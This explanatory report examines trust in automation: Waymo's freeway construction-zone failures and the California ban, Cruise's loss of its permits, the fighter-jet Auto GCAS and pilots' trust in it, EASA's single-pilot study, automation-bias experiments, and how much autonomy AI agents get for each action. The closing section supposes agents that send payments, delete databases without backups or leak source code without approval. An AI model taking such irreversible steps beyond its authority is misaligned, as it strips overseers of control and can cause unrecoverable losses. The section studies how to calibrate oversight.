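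Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a Waymo car hit from behind while stopped in traffic adds to the total. The human baseline also ignores fault, which makes the comparison fair, but it measures involvement in crashes more than quality of driving. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human baseline, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other drivers hit them from behind only 40% less often, so other people's mistakes probably cause many of Waymo's remaining crashes.

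Waymo also leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to a crash between others, because police records treat human drivers the same way. Dangerous maneuvers that don't cause a crash, such as swerving into a closed lane and missing everyone, aren't counted either.

### Closed lanes and an officer out of sight

Waymo avoided freeways for years and began offering driverless freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. The first cluster of failures came the following spring. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to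 avoiding other hazards.

Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up as it passed construction signs and lights, with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He told his fiancée that they were going to die.

Waymo stopped its freeway trips and recalled all 3,871 cars that could make them. The recall was a software update, which every car had received by 29 June. The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, slow down near them and give them priority over other hazards. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, although Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to July, starting with Phoenix on 29 July. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

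The update didn't solve the problem. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 6 November, Waymo limited the cars' driving area to avoid closures, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven incidents.

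The most widely seen incident happened on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California Highway Patrol cars were holding back traffic so that workers could clear debris from the road, a procedure called a traffic break. A driverless Waymo passed the stopped traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars until several officers blocked its path. Freedom Bunker reports that a video of it drew more than 3.3 million views.

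On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving on any freeway in the state without a person at the wheel. The DMV said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Besides the traffic break, it cited three cars that had entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates that incident to 5 November, so these may not be the three cars that Waymo reported for 9 November.

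The DMV's order became public on 17 November. By then, Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Two days later, it filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 vehicles. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) describes both recalls as covering the company's whole driverless fleet.

The first recall concerned closed freeway lanes. The second came from a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signaled the Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view, the intersection seemed clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The software had recognized the signal but didn't keep the car stopped once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating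 its cars to address this on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

A similar fault had appeared at school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus but set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo also recalled cars in May 2026 because they might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

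In early December 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were still off the freeways. Tiền Phong's 2 December report describes only a temporary remedy, which Waymo had applied to every car by 11 November. Waymo said it was still working on a permanent one. Its taxis continued to run on surface streets, where they provide more than half a million trips a week, and it kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

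### Why the average didn't settle the matter

Waymo's best evidence comes from surface streets. Its human baseline excludes freeways because its cars had driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison. Quartz (2026) also notes that the cars in the dataset kept to urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance. The record of 271.3 million miles is therefore very weak evidence of how a car will behave at a freeway closure at night.

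Miles are also the wrong unit for a problem that arises only at closures. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once in 50,000 freeway miles and wrongly enters one closure in 20 (these numbers are invented, since the real rates aren't public). It would make this error only once per million miles, but a road crew working behind the cones would face a 5% chance that the next Waymo to meet the closure will drive in. Without a rate for human drivers, nobody can say whether Waymo did worse than people at closures.

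An error on a freeway is also likely to do more harm. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* points out that at city speeds a car can often escape a confusing situation by braking, while at around 60 miles an hour a mistake near a worker is almost always fatal. A car can request help from a remote employee, but a reply takes time. In five seconds, a car travels about 180 feet at 25 miles an hour and 475 feet at 65.

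The failures also came in groups. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, and three did so near Burlingame. When a human driver misreads a line of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but every Waymo on the same software may make the same mistake. As at Knight Capital, a single fault can produce many errors before someone stops it. A working update can correct the whole fleet just as quickly.

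The June update hadn't worked well enough, which was central to the DMV's reasoning. The agency said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. A company's claim to have fixed a fault therefore needs separate evidence.

Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested in comments to The Verge, reported by Clubic, that Waymo's move toward "end-to-end" AI may explain these failures. This kind of AI learns to drive from examples instead of following rules that engineers write. It can make mistakes over a small detail, such as a gap between two cones, when something familiar appears in an unusual setting. That fits the May incidents, in which cars drove through such gaps, but Waymo didn't say in its filing whether the change of method caused them.

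Of the four possible obstacles, the cars' ability seems to have been the one that limited freeway driving. Waymo stopped its driverless trips in states where no order applied, so the law alone can't explain the halt, though the company may also have wanted to protect its reputation or avoid similar orders elsewhere. Passengers' reluctance doesn't explain it either, since customers had complained about longer routes when Waymo avoided freeways. Better evidence would have helped only if the cars could handle closures, and the incidents showed that they sometimes couldn't.

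### Permission for one kind of road

California's regulators can trust Waymo in some settings without trusting it everywhere, because they approve driverless cars for an operational design domain, the set of places and conditions in which a system may drive itself. In August 2026, for example, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan after Waymo had gained permission to drive a new vehicle in a larger area.

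To protect the public, the DMV can remove one part of this permission under rules it adopted in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also describes temporary zones that driverless cars must leave or avoid during an emergency. A company may face restrictions or a suspension if its cars do not comply. The November order used the power to remove only part of the permission, so it did not affect the surface-street service, for which there was good evidence.

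A narrow restriction also makes it clear what evidence would justify lifting it. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. If the standard were wrongly entering fewer than one in 1,000 closures, with 95% confidence, Waymo's cars would need to handle about 3,000 varied closures in a row correctly, with a specialist ready to take over. That test would be large but practical, unlike a demand for hundreds of millions more miles.

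On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, which took them off every road in the state. The DMV said that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

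According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later reported that employees had tried to play the full video but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

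A human driver had caused the first collision, and engineers could correct the software that made the taxi drag the pedestrian. The lost trust was harder to repair because regulators depend on companies for videos, crash reports and mileage. If a company conceals the worst part of one crash, officials have reason to doubt its other reports, including accurate ones that would count in its favor. Trust justified by a long record can therefore disappear even if the cars drive as well as before.

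Pony.ai, another driverless car company, had a different outcome at first. A software error switched off the automation in one of its cars, which quickly hit barriers in the roadway. According to a California State Assembly paper, NHTSA accepted the company's immediate correction, and the DMV restored its permit by late 2022 on condition that a safety driver was in the car. The crash was much less serious than Cruise's, so openness can't fully explain the different outcome, but regulators could at least judge the correction on its merits.

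### The case against caution

Restricting driverless cars that are safer than human drivers can lead to more deaths. Waymo has estimated that it prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites another RAND study, which modeled the choice between releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers and waiting years for much safer ones. Releasing them early prevented more harm in the model. On this view, which the neurosurgeon in the New York Times shares, a regulator who stops the cars after a frightening video protects people from a visible danger but exposes them to a larger, more familiar one.

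Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, made a similar argument when the IIHS study came out. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he said people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video". Growth can also make a safe fleet look dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile fell.

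A rough calculation suggests that the freeway halt could lead to about one extra serious-injury crash every five weeks. This assumes that the halt moves a million miles of freeway travel a week from Waymo to human drivers, and that Waymo has the same advantage on freeways as on surface streets, where it has about 0.2 fewer serious-injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. The actual increase is probably smaller, because many passengers will still take a Waymo by a slower route.

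That estimate also assumes that Waymo is safer than human drivers on freeways, which nobody has shown. The RAND argument holds only if the cars are at least slightly better than human drivers where they will operate, and Waymo has published no freeway comparison. California's DMV also acted on more than one video, citing construction-zone incidents going back to May, a recall that hadn't prevented more of them, and three cars near Burlingame.

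The averages also don't show who bears the risk. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless car and gets a convenient trip, but a worker repairing a freeway gets nothing from it and can't easily move out of its way. Fewer crashes at city intersections wouldn't protect that worker. The argument that caution leads to deaths is much stronger against a halt on surface streets, where both Waymo and IIHS have found a clear benefit, but California left those streets open.

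## Automatic flight recovery and how people respond to risk

California's road workers would probably have been safe if driverless taxis had not been driving near them. By contrast, a fighter pilot who faints in a steep dive will almost certainly die without help. The US Air Force lets software take the controls from the pilot in that situation, even though a mistake by the software could also kill.

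The software, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is designed to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground because they don't notice the danger or can't respond to it. A hard turn can drain blood from a pilot's brain, and in cloud the inner ear can make a banked aircraft feel level. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and about half of F-16 losses to ground collisions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same share of deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses, perhaps because the 26% figure also covers other aircraft.

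### Acting at the last moment

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a digital terrain map. As the ground gets closer, two arrowheads called chevrons move toward each other on the pilot's display to warn that the system is about to act. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override the system.

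In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a training flight on which a student fainted during a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, radioed "Two recover" three times, but the student couldn't respond. Less than four seconds before impact, the aircraft rolled upright and climbed.

The designers gave Auto GCAS three rules, in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, so it must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. Second, it must not impede the pilot, who may need to fly low, attack ground targets or stay in close formation. Third, it must avoid a collision with the ground.

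Preventing ground collisions is Auto GCAS's purpose, but it ranks last among the design priorities because the system also runs on ordinary flights, very few of which would end in a ground collision. Suppose that ten flights in a million would hit the ground (an invented figure). Over those million flights, software that prevented all ten crashes but caused a fatal accident on one flight in 50,000 would save ten aircraft and destroy 20. The designers therefore accepted that the system would miss some crashes, and aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds that had happened before.

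Earlier systems only sounded warnings, which were prone to false alarms and couldn't help an unconscious pilot. The second rule meant finding out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery needless. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew toward terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

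The engineers used these tests to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots no longer consider a recovery premature and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. Time is a better measure than height above the ground, which earlier efforts had used. An aircraft at 1,000 feet has ten seconds left if it is descending at 100 feet a second, but only one second if it is descending at 1,000 feet a second.

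Waiting also helps the software identify which pilots are in trouble. Suppose 1,000 dives look dangerous five seconds before the last possible recovery, but 999 are deliberate and the pilots will pull out by themselves. Software that acted immediately would interrupt 999 maneuvers to save one aircraft. If it waits, those 999 pilots pull out and only the one in trouble is left. The delay does no harm as long as the recovery still works, and by the end of it the remaining aircraft would probably crash without intervention.

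Automatic flight recovery may override a pilot because the pilot is otherwise about to crash. A system that worked only half the time would still halve the deaths among these pilots. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) generally keeps airmen in charge of when to use autonomy, but makes an exception when time is very short or loss of life is imminent.

### Nearly 30 years to reach the fleet

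ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety, dates the system's development to 1983 or earlier. By the mid-1980s, the Air Force was working on it with an experimental F-16. The system worked, but data storage was not yet good enough for operational aircraft, according to NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Shapiro reports that better digital maps made the system fully functional by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the program because of an analysis of accident data.

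In 2003, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis and found that it counted accidents without the flying hours needed to turn the counts into rates. When he added the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. He calculated that each dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 worth of aircraft, and NLR says the savings ultimately convinced the Pentagon.

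Flight tests of the current system began in 2009, and it entered service on F-16s in late 2014. Pilots had put up "fierce resistance", according to ASASI, but their distrust probably wasn't the main cause of the delay. At first the technology wasn't ready for ordinary aircraft, and later the Air Force relied on a faulty analysis. It approved the system after Mapes corrected the evidence, although many pilots still disliked the idea.

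By the end of the laboratory's tests in 2010, Auto GCAS had made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the trials were independent and resembled real emergencies, the rule of three would put the chance of a failed recovery below about 0.18%. Even if the true chance were many times higher, a pilot who would otherwise probably crash would be far safer with the system. But the tests are much weaker evidence of how often it would interrupt normal flying. By the same rule, even 103 ordinary flights without a needless recovery would show only that such recoveries happen on fewer than about 3% of flights.

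Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force had expected it to save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s. The US Navy is to begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

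These counts depend on judging what the pilot would have done without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents in F-22s, newer fighters that use a simpler version of the system with a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts only one.

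In one disputed case in 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending toward the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet a minute when a warning sounded at 1,540 feet. At that rate, the aircraft would have hit the water in about ten seconds. The pilot recovered without the software taking control, so whether this counts as a save depends on whether he would have noticed in time without the warning.

### What changed pilots' minds

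Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so it can protect them only if they are willing to leave it on. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about what had affected their trust in the system. The interviews lasted 20 to 60 minutes, and the researchers looked for recurring themes.

The system's ability to avoid false alarms influenced pilots' trust the most. Pilots accepted a recovery if it used much of the aircraft's available performance and came neither too early nor too late. They also trusted the system because they had seen it work reliably, the chevrons let them anticipate its recoveries, and it made the same wings-level pull-up that they had learned in training. The pilots were a few experts with long experience of the system, and some of the researchers worked for the organizations that had developed it, so the results are weak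 evidence of how an ordinary squadron would react.

A larger study followed about 500 F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018, during the system's first years of service. Lyons (2021) summarizes the results in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

| Year of study | Surveys | Interviews | Pilots' trust | Activation rate | Main influences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% | Early errors, confusion about the system, an early save |
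| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% | Good performance, a video of a student's rescue, concern about a new kind of needless activation |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% | Well-known saves, training, a coming fix for the needless activations |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about Auto GCAS and had heard both good and bad stories about it. Some units flew with it off, and some pilots turned it off for formation flying. Pilots who saw clear benefits in it and thought it performed well trusted it more. The "tipping point" came when pilots saw the video of a student's rescue, which Lyons says became "kind of legendary".

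Training also made the recovery familiar. Pilots practiced with a related function that lets them start an automatic recovery themselves, so many had felt the maneuver before they needed it. By the third year, Auto GCAS was part of the pilot curriculum.

Failing to stop an F-16 from hitting the ground was as dangerous an error in the third year as in the first, and so was pulling up needlessly in close formation. Trust rose because pilots got to know the system and heard about people it had saved. The record of 1,670 successful test recoveries had been available since 2010, but it evidently persuaded fewer pilots than one video of a rescue did. A single rescue adds very little evidence of reliability to that record, so pilots had previously trusted the system less than the tests warranted.

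Needless activations interrupt pilots only briefly, but they can lead pilots to turn the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of ground collisions and pilots always leave it on. A more sensitive version would prevent 99% if left on, but it interrupts more maneuvers. If pilots respond by switching it off on 2% of the flights where they would have needed it, it prevents about 97% of collisions, which makes it less safe than the first version even though it is better at detecting danger.

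The activation rates suggest that many recoveries were unnecessary. Lyons doesn't define the rate, but it probably means the share of pilots who had experienced an activation, which would be about 26 of the 77 surveyed in the third year. As of July 2020, AFRL counted only 11 pilots saved in the whole F-16 fleet, so most activations were either needless or close calls that the pilot might have survived. Auto GCAS is meant to act only when a crash is probable, but it sometimes acts when one isn't, which is why the rule against doing harm comes first.

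High trust has its own risks. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed Auto GCAS would always save them, or use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could safely fly. By the third year of the later study, pilots were using the chevrons for strafing (firing at ground targets from low altitude) in both training and operations. This may be a sensible use of a good display, but it could also offset some of the safety the system had added.

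### The airliner's second pilot

Airlines might save money if one pilot could fly alone for part of a trip. Manufacturers have suggested that cockpits are automated enough for one pilot to sleep during long stretches of cruise while the other stays at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having both pilots on duty. The study also considered flights with only one pilot aboard from takeoff to landing.

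A consortium led by NLR carried out the work, according to FLYER. In September 2024, researchers ran experiments in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich to examine pilots' workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and when equipment failed. EASA published the results as part of the larger study.

The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that with current cockpits, equivalent safety between one-pilot and two-pilot operation "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots. Even using two pilots for takeoff and landing and only one for cruise didn't meet the standard.

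Auto GCAS takes over a fighter jet when the pilot is probably about to crash. An airline that replaces one of its two pilots with a machine, by contrast, gives up a working safeguard on every flight. Nearly all of those flights would have landed safely with both pilots, so the machine has to match a very good record, and the benefit of replacing the pilot is mostly financial.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot flying alone becomes incapacitated once in a million hours, and the automated cockpit fails to cope with one such emergency in 100. That would cause one disaster in 100 million hours, ten times the limit of one in a billion commonly set for catastrophic failures in civil aviation. To meet the limit, the cockpit could fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require it to handle about 3,000 realistic emergencies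 without a failure. Engineers could simulate that many, but they would also have to show that the simulator reproduced what happens when the pilot flying alone collapses while the other is asleep.

EASA has paused its work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor a pilot's health and detect security threats before it reconsiders. This suggests that today's cockpits lack necessary equipment as well as evidence, so more tests of them wouldn't be enough.

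Pilots' unions have also campaigned against the idea, and AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reports that the pause followed their opposition. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but the study identified the safety problems independently.

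Neither side regards the question as closed. The same AFM article said Airbus would probably continue its research, and Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reported that pilots' representatives called the result "not a final verdict". Dubois wrote in Aviation Week's *Daily Memo* that the report marked a "change of heart" at EASA.

### Do people rely less on machines when errors cost more?

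Regulators can wait for enough evidence before relying on a machine, but individuals often decide in seconds. Experiments can change the stakes while keeping the machine the same to test whether people become more cautious when errors have worse consequences.

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) gave 143 people a choice between an algorithm that succeeded 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeded 60% of the time. Some participants read about tasks where a failure could be serious, such as driving a car or assessing medical scans, and others read about less important tasks, such as choosing recipes. About half of those with a serious task chose the human, compared with a little over a quarter of those with a less important one.

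This is the reverse of what the error rates justify. Over 100 tasks, the algorithm would make 30 errors on average and the human 40, so choosing the human would mean ten more errors. The more serious each error is, the more harm that choice does. Participants may have had another reason to choose the human, such as wanting someone to be responsible. They were also only imagining the consequences of a bad choice.

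In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2012), forty participants chose routes for a military convoy with advice from a person and information from an automated map. When the routes carried a higher risk of attack, participants followed the human adviser less, which suggests that they relied more on the map. But when asked, they didn't report any change in how much they intended to rely on the person.

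Hoesterey and Onnasch (2023) separated trust from behavior more directly in *The effect of risk on trust attitude and trust behavior in interaction with information and decision automation*. Participants diagnosed faults in virtual reality with an automated aid. To raise the risk, the experimenters set the task at a greater height, where a mistake could lead to a virtual fall. The added risk didn't change how much people said they trusted the aid. People whose aid recommended a decision checked it less than people whose aid only organized the information, but this difference was much smaller when the risk was high.

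The three experiments don't support a simple rule that people rely less on machines when more is at stake. As the stakes rose, people favored a human expert more in the first experiment and less in the second. The third suggests that people may check a machine more carefully without trusting it less, at least when checking is easy. The participants knew they were safe, so the results may not hold in real danger.

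People often don't check an automated aid's advice, even when they have the information to do so. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their gauges showed that it was wrong.

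Professional pilots show automation bias too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator, and some shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. Telling pilots they would have to account for their decisions didn't reliably help. Those who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. An organization can't necessarily create that feeling by reminding people how serious a mistake would be.

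*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would rely on an unreliable robot in an apparent emergency. The robot guided each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it took a wrong turn into another room and circled there before finding the right one. The experimenters then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot directed them toward an exit they hadn't used, although they could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost.

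In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed six people toward a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two tried to go in, two waited beside the robot, and only two left the way they had entered.

The participants may have thought that a robot built for emergencies would be better at evacuations than at finding meeting rooms. Some may have suspected that the fire was staged and done what the experiment seemed to require. The study also doesn't show that danger made people trust the robot more, because everyone had followed it before the alarm too. But it does show that people followed the robot instead of taking a route they already knew, despite an apparent threat to their lives and a recent example of the robot's unreliability.

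The trust people feel, then, doesn't reliably change with the stakes. F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS while the stakes stayed the same, and people in a smoky hallway followed a robot that had just failed at an easier task. But reliance sometimes changes with risk, as in the virtual-reality experiment, where people had the time and information to check. People in the hallway had little time, and a robot was directing them. If designers want people to be more careful when errors are more serious, a warning about the consequences is unlikely to be enough. People also need a quick way to check whether the machine is wrong, and enough time to use it.

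## AI agents: cheap actions, irreversible actions and a withheld model

Auto GCAS makes one kind of decision, but an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools, can make many kinds during a single job. An agent asked to pay a company's overdue bills might read invoices, edit a spreadsheet, email a supplier, delete old records and send money. A wrong cell in the spreadsheet takes a minute to correct, but the company may never recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

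### Autonomy set action by action

With a perfect check that costs $1, the highest acceptable error rate is again $1 divided by the cost of an error. The losses in this table are invented.

| Action | Loss if it is wrong | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | $0.10 | No limit, since the check costs more than the error |
| Edit a spreadsheet that keeps old versions | $5 | One in 5 |
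| Email a supplier | $200 | One in 200 |
| Delete a customer database that has a backup | $500 | One in 500 |
| Pay a $20,000 bill | $20,000 | One in 20,000 |
| Delete a customer database that has no backup | $500,000 | One in 500,000 |

An agent that gets one action in 1,000 wrong, whatever the action, may read, edit and email by itself but should ask before it pays. It may delete the database by itself only if there is a backup. By the rule of three, the company could let the agent email suppliers alone after about 600 emails without an error. It would need 60,000 error-free payments before letting the agent pay alone, and 1.5 million error-free deletions before letting it delete the database without a backup.

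Most of these differences come from whether someone can undo the action and how far its effects reach. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about its programming agent, describes a severity scale based on both. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a database that customers depend on scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The same command can differ in reach depending on its destination. Sending code to a team's private store is routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak, so Anthropic's software checks the destination first.

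The harm an action causes can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Reading a confidential file harms nobody until the agent quotes it in an email, and permissions that treat each action separately may allow the combination.

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence needed should depend on who reviews the result. If a developer reads a small code change before accepting it, the main question is whether the change is correct. If the agent installs the same change unreviewed, a subtle fault may go unnoticed until the program fails in use. The developer then also needs to know how serious a failure would be, how soon someone would detect it and how easily they could recover. The paper proposes a way to classify deployments but doesn't measure these quantities.

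People seem to draw similar distinctions without a formula. For *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students completed five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and rated each one from 1 to 5. They trusted the agent least (3.10) and most wanted it to ask first (4.65) when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. Identifying which file to hand in for a graded assignment had higher stakes but didn't cause the same drop in trust, probably because the students could check the answer.

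The students also disliked the agent acting without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret" and conclude that irreversibility combined with visibility to outsiders matters more than stakes alone. That is plausible, but only the email task had both features, so something else about emailing a professor could explain the scores. The result does fit Lee and See's observation that people can trust one function of a machine without trusting the whole machine.

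### When to interrupt a long task

Most agents carry out a job of 10 or 30 steps and show the user the result at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use agents this way, and seven were dissatisfied. When the result was wrong, users usually confirmed that something had gone wrong, read through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

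Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a scheduling problem. If the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it at step j, the expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + K + R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the result at step j, and V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step k. The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j where the first error could be. D is the time the user spends finding that error, K is the time spent explaining the correction, and R is the time the agent spends redoing steps m to j. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first error is at m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). A program works backward from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest total expected time.

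An agent might take 20 seconds for each step of an eight-step shopping task. If it makes a mistake on the first step and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. A check after step four cuts the redone work to 80 seconds. If the mistake is on the last step, the earlier check only takes up the user's time.

The experiment found the same pattern when 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, once with checks only at the end and once with intermediate checks scheduled using the model. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. It saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Users spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing errors, and the agent had less to redo. Thirty-nine of the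 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every paired trial contained an error. At the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would finish without one, and extra checks would only slow those tasks down. If the checks add 4.5% to the time for those tasks too, the average saving falls to roughly 7 or 8%. They also assumed in their model that users recognize errors when they see them, but in the study of eight people, users missed an error in five of 40 trials.

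A larger limitation, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, is that the model accounts only for time spent. At $30 an hour, the 36 seconds saved are worth about 30 cents, so one mistaken, nonrefundable $300 booking would cancel the savings from 1,000 tasks. Each check also comes after the agent has acted. That works for a spreadsheet, where redoing a step repairs the damage, but it is too late for a payment.

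Zhou and colleagues suggest counting money, risk and emotional toll as well as the time spent redoing work. They also suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, even when the system estimates that the agent is accurate. Such checks make sense when there is too little evidence to rely on that estimate, as will usually be the case for irreversible actions.

### An agent that decides when to ask

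A fixed schedule suits a long task made of similar steps. In other work, an agent needs help with only some tasks and has to identify which ones. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that keeps requests for help rare while limiting how often the agent goes without help it needs. Help can come from a person or from a tool, such as a database.

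Kiyani and colleagues limit the missed-support error. Among cases where help would have materially improved the result, this is the share in which the agent acted alone. Limiting this error differs from asking whenever the agent is unsure, because sometimes the person it would ask knows no more than it does. They prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the probability that help would improve the result is above a threshold.

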